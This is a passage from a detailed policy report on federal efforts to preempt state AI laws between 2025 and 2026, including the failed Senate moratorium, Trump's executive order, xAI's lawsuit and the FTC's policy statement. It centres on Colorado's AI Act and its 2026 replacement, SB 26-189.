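Accounts of the ruling differ partly because the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, considered the provision twice. She cleared it on June 21, according to CFO Dive, which cited an announcement by Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025) noted that the provision would therefore not need 60 votes.

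Five days later, senators said the parliamentarian had reopened her review and wanted the provision rewritten, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On June 27, Senate Democrats announced her revised advice that she would accept the provision if states that kept enforcing their AI laws risked only the new $500 million, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported. Reports that she approved the moratorium are correct but incomplete if they omit this condition.

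It remained doubtful that the moratorium's text complied with the Byrd Rule. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that a court would probably read the condition as covering the entire BEAD program. They thought the problem remained in the version circulating on the afternoon of June 30. The same day, Cantwell made a similar argument about a new amendment and Cruz denied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

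Arnold and Bullock also pointed out that the text said states may not "enforce" AI laws and did not make losing federal money the only penalty for doing so. If Colorado had accepted the money and later sued a software vendor under its AI Act, the vendor could probably have used the moratorium as a defense. The provision would then have worked much like the outright ban it had replaced.

### Which laws the opponents defended

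The sponsors of Colorado-style bills were among the first to object. The co-signers of the open letter that Hester and Marcus adapted for Lawfare on May 19 included Rodriguez of Colorado, Maroney of Connecticut, Maldonado of Virginia and Gonzalez of New York. Counting Hester, at least five Democrats on the Working Group's steering committee signed, but none of its three Republicans did.

The letter defended Colorado's law as a way to "ensure transparency and accountability" when AI is used in crucial decisions. But it mentioned the law just after noting that twenty states had regulated deepfakes in election campaigns, and it gave similar prominence to California's failed attempt to make AI companies liable for catastrophic damage. It also argued that the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

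The letter overstated the moratorium's reach in places. It warned that the moratorium would undo "literally every bit of state privacy legislation", but Cantwell and Zweifel-Keegan both expected it to block mainly the parts of those laws on automated decisions.

Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium. According to Castor's summary at the hearing, their letter defended laws against AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls. The Transparency Coalition reported that 520 state legislators, including 260 Republicans and 259 Democrats, signed another letter of opposition in early June. Few of the Republicans could have been defending a Colorado-style law, since only Colorado had one. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, also counted 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

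The most important Republican opponent in the Senate was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She argued that the first Senate version would undermine state laws protecting consumers' privacy and children's safety online. Tennessee had a large music industry, the ELVIS Act, and a privacy law that let people opt out of profiling. Like Cantwell, Blackburn had sponsored federal AI bills, so she did not object to national rules in principle.

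Colorado's approach had defenders, chiefly people who had written similar bills and groups such as AI Now. But opponents of the moratorium mostly defended other laws. A moratorium that covered only algorithmic discrimination bills would have given Blackburn and many Republican state officials much less reason to object. It would also have done little about most of the thousand bills that supporters cited as the reason for acting.

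### The compromise and the vote

To win Blackburn's support, Cruz agreed with her to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the Senate's 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Republican Susan Collins of Maine in proposing to remove the moratorium.

Blackburn's change of position may have been decisive. Axios had calculated that if every Democrat voted to remove the provision, only four Republicans would need to join them. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had publicly opposed the moratorium, and Collins was sponsoring the amendment. If all three voted for removal, Blackburn would provide the fourth Republican vote.

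On July 1 the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The contest was probably closer than the vote suggests. Once the amendment to strike it had enough support to pass, other Republicans had little to gain by defending a provision that was going to fail. The count therefore doesn't measure how many senators would have accepted the moratorium if the compromise had held.

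The proposal would have used broadband funding to restrict state AI laws without creating any national rules for AI, so senators were not voting on whether a federal law should replace Colorado's. A senator could have opposed the proposal and still wanted preemption.

The House's 215–214 vote in May is an equally poor measure of support, because members were voting on a whole budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later came out against the moratorium. The Senate passed the package 51–50 without the moratorium, and Trump signed it on July 4. Guthrie promised to keep trying, saying that "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

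## What did the AI Action Plan and later federal measures do about state AI laws?

Three weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium, the Trump administration took a milder approach in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The plan threatened some states with the loss of federal money but did not forbid any state to enforce its AI laws. Over the following year, the administration issued an executive order, joined a lawsuit and proposed a policy statement through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), all of which singled out Colorado. None of these steps preempted Colorado's law, which the state replaced in May 2026.

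### What the Plan asked for

The Plan addresses state law in only a few sentences, in a section on red tape. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration said that AI-related federal funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but it left states free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The Plan didn't define either kind of law, and this passage named no state.

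The AI Action Plan directed the White House's Office of Management and Budget to work with agencies that run discretionary AI programs, in which the agency has some choice over who gets the money. Those agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

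Under the Plan, a Colorado agency that applied for a federal grant to train workers in AI might have received less money because of the Colorado AI Act. But the state's attorney general could still have enforced the Act, and the Denver employer would still have had to prepare impact assessments, unlike under the House moratorium.

Tech Policy Press called the funding passage a "soft moratorium". That description fits only if the money is enough to sway state legislators, and the Plan gave no amount. In Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said Trump's approach would leave states and companies in "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty". A legislator drafting a bill on résumé screeners could not have known whether federal officials would consider it prudent.

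Another passage in the Plan might have changed one of Colorado's standards without preempting state law. The Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado's Act used that framework as a benchmark for employers' risk programs and as part of a legal defense.

The administration had limited room to go further alone, because preemption has to rest on the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute, or a rule that an agency makes under powers Congress gave it. Congress also controls federal spending, so agencies can attach only the grant conditions that the underlying law permits. The Supreme Court has required such conditions to be clear and related to the program's purpose. It is also hard to see how Colorado's rules on hiring software would interfere with the FCC's regulation of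 communications networks.

### Dean Ball's part in the Plan

Ball, who had spent early 2025 criticizing Colorado-style bills, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, and announced his departure on August 11. The National Cryptologic Foundation's biography, *Dean Woodley Ball*, calls him the Plan's "primary staff drafter". *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025), published by his next employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, credits him with "a key role in drafting" it. Both organizations had reason to flatter him, but MeriTalk also reported that he had played a large part.

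A copy of the Plan posted by Chiang shows that Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed it. Ball, a leading critic of Colorado's approach, helped write the Plan, but that doesn't prove he wrote the sentences on state law or, if he did, that he had Colorado in mind. Those sentences were also weaker than the preemption he had called for in January.

### The defense bill and the December order

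In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, which can carry unrelated measures because Congress reliably passes it. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that a draft executive order leaked on November 20 and then appeared to stall. The House leaders gave up in early December, and Trump signed the order on December 11 after Congress had again failed to act.

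The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three complaints about state laws: they form a patchwork of fifty regimes that is hardest on startups, they increasingly require "ideological bias" in AI models, and some regulate beyond the state's borders. The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's, as an example of the bias complaint. Trump wrote that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

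That objection differs from the one Polis raised in 2024, which was about complexity and compliance costs, and it is only partly convincing. A résumé screener's score predicts who would do a job well, so a vendor that stops penalizing career gaps makes its scores more accurate if gaps do not predict performance. Trump's objection is stronger if they do, because removing the penalty could then make the scores less accurate. But Colorado's Act covered only *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact, a qualification the order omits. Discrimination law generally lets an employer keep a selection criterion that the job requires, even if it excludes more women than men.

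Trump gave the attorney general thirty days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Commerce Department had ninety days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including at least those that require models to alter "truthful outputs" or that might compel unconstitutional disclosures.

States on that list would lose access, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", to some of the money from BEAD, the broadband program Cruz had tried to use in the Senate. The order applied only to "non-deployment funds", which are left over after a state has paid to build its networks. The department also had to explain how fragmented AI rules threatened broadband projects, probably to show that the condition was related to the program's purpose.

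The order also directed all agencies to consider conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state with an offending law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Colorado would then have had to choose between enforcing its law and receiving the grants, much as it would have under the Senate's moratorium, but without Congress having voted to authorize the condition.

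Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules but exempt those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The exemptions addressed some of the objections that had helped defeat the moratorium, but they did not cover Colorado-style laws. They also applied only to the proposed bill, so the task force could still challenge a child safety law.

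The law firm Baker Botts (2026) pointed out that the order did not itself preempt or invalidate any state law. Attorney General Pam Bondi established the task force on January 9, 2026.

### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), the company argued that an AI model is protected expression. That argument seems more plausible for the text xAI's chatbot writes than for a score an AI model gives a résumé.

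On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that it was the department's first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules. The department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection both by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

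The first argument reaches far beyond Colorado, since federal employment law has also long restricted hiring tests that screen out more of one group without a business need. The second is specific to the Act, which exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A court could have accepted either argument without any preemption law from Congress.

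No court decided whether the Act was constitutional. An April 27 order barred Colorado from enforcing it (PPC Land, 2026), but Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the order was issued because a new bill would probably soon replace the Act.

### What Colorado changed, and why

Colorado had been trying to rewrite the Act since before the Plan appeared. After amendments failed in spring 2025, Polis called a special session in August to settle the matter before the Act took effect in February 2026. The bills introduced in that session also stalled. Days before it closed, Rodriguez proposed just delaying the Act until June 30, 2026, and the legislature agreed. Polis then convened a work group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, which negotiated the basis of a replacement.

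Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It keeps most of what a job applicant would see and drops most of the employer's internal paperwork, as a comparison based on Arnold & Porter's account makes clear:

| | SB 24-205, which never took effect | SB 26-189, due to start January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Any computation on personal data that materially influences a consequential decision, with exemptions for routine tasks |
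| Discrimination | A duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; existing state discrimination law applies |
| Employer's internal work | Risk management program, impact assessments and annual reviews | None of these |
| Applicant's rights | Notice beforehand; reasons, correction of data and an appeal after a rejection | Notice beforehand; access to data, correction and human review after an adverse outcome |
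| Vendor's documentation | Uses, data and limitations, plus discrimination risks and data governance | Uses, data categories, limitations, instructions and notice of updates |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after sixty days to fix the problem |

The Denver employer would therefore still have to tell applicants about its résumé screener and arrange for a person to review a rejection if the applicant asked. It would no longer have to look for discrimination in advance, but it could be liable if the screener discriminated unlawfully. The vendor would not be liable for a use it had not intended, and neither company could shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other by contract. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

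The new law is broader in one respect, since its definition can include an old-fashioned scoring formula that most people wouldn't call AI. But it no longer covers decisions about legal services.

The timing suggests that federal pressure contributed to Colorado's revision of its AI Act at the end but did not prompt it. Polis had doubted the Act from the start. Rodriguez's failed spring 2025 bill, which he introduced before the House moratorium appeared, already dropped the duty of reasonable care and relied on existing discrimination law, two of the main changes in SB 26-189. The delay and the work group also came before Trump's December order.

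Local industry had pressed for changes throughout. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new law to several years of negotiation and notes that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was already skeptical of the Act, according to Jenner & Block. Its sponsor, Rodriguez, had also softened, telling CBS News, "It was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

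Still, EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that earlier attempts had failed despite this local pressure. The order and the lawsuit gave the Act's defenders another reason to compromise, since they might otherwise lose the whole law in court. The June 30 deadline also gave them a reason to compromise, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed. The most likely explanation is that local opposition determined most of the new law's content and federal pressure made another failure less likely.

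### The FTC's objection to the new law

Federal objections to Colorado's AI legislation continued after SB 26-189. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that Trump's order had required. The FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC acknowledged the new law, SB 26-189, but found that it "poses many of the same concerns", mainly because of its liability provisions.

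The FTC's theory starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. Users expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company deceives them if it secretly distorts those answers to serve some other aim. If a state law pushes companies to do this, it conflicts with Section 5, and the federal law prevails. Lawyers call this implied preemption because nothing in the FTC Act expressly overrides state law on the subject.

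The theory is weak where it assumes that a vendor would keep its changes secret. A vendor could adjust its résumé screener to avoid unlawful discrimination and tell its customers about the change. It would then comply with Colorado's law without deceiving anyone, so the two laws need not conflict. If the threat of liability is enough for preemption, the theory could also make an ordinary civil rights statute vulnerable whenever an employer uses software, because SB 26-189 mainly applies Colorado's existing discrimination law to automated decisions.

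A policy statement has little legal force. The FTC could sue a vendor under Section 5, but a court would decide for itself whether the federal law displaced Colorado's. In March, TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) raised the possibility that the administration hoped states would simply give way. The think tank quoted FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had criticized agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that it could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced, and that policing the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment.

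The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until July 31. The commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

### Preemption in Congress in 2026

In Congress, the main proposals moved away from the subject of Colorado's law. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had defended the House moratorium, and Trahan had opposed it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) described the text as a discussion draft for public comment before a formal bill.

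A draft House bill would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The earlier House moratorium included no such federal rules.

The ban's wording suggests it was aimed at frontier safety bills. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) likewise described the draft as preempting laws on AI development. Colorado's rules for the Denver employer concern the use of AI, so they would probably have survived. It is less clear whether the vendor's duties would have, because they include describing the data used to train its product. But those duties arise from the product's use in decisions about people, so they fit awkwardly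 under a ban on laws "targeting" model development.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk. A cosponsor said it targets the "handful of companies" that develop the most advanced models, a group that does not include employers that buy hiring software.

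By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither proposal. Any bill it does not pass by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

Other states have also acted on automated decisions. In 2025, California adopted detailed rules that let people opt out of such decisions, which Colorado's new law does not. Connecticut, where Maroney's bills had repeatedly failed, passed a law in 2026 that prevents employers from defending against a discrimination claim by blaming their software. A company hiring in all three states will have to manage real differences between their rules, though much smaller ones than opponents predicted in early 2025.

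Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay Colorado's new law. If it doesn't, the Denver employer must start notifying applicants on January 1, 2027, a few days before the new Congress meets.
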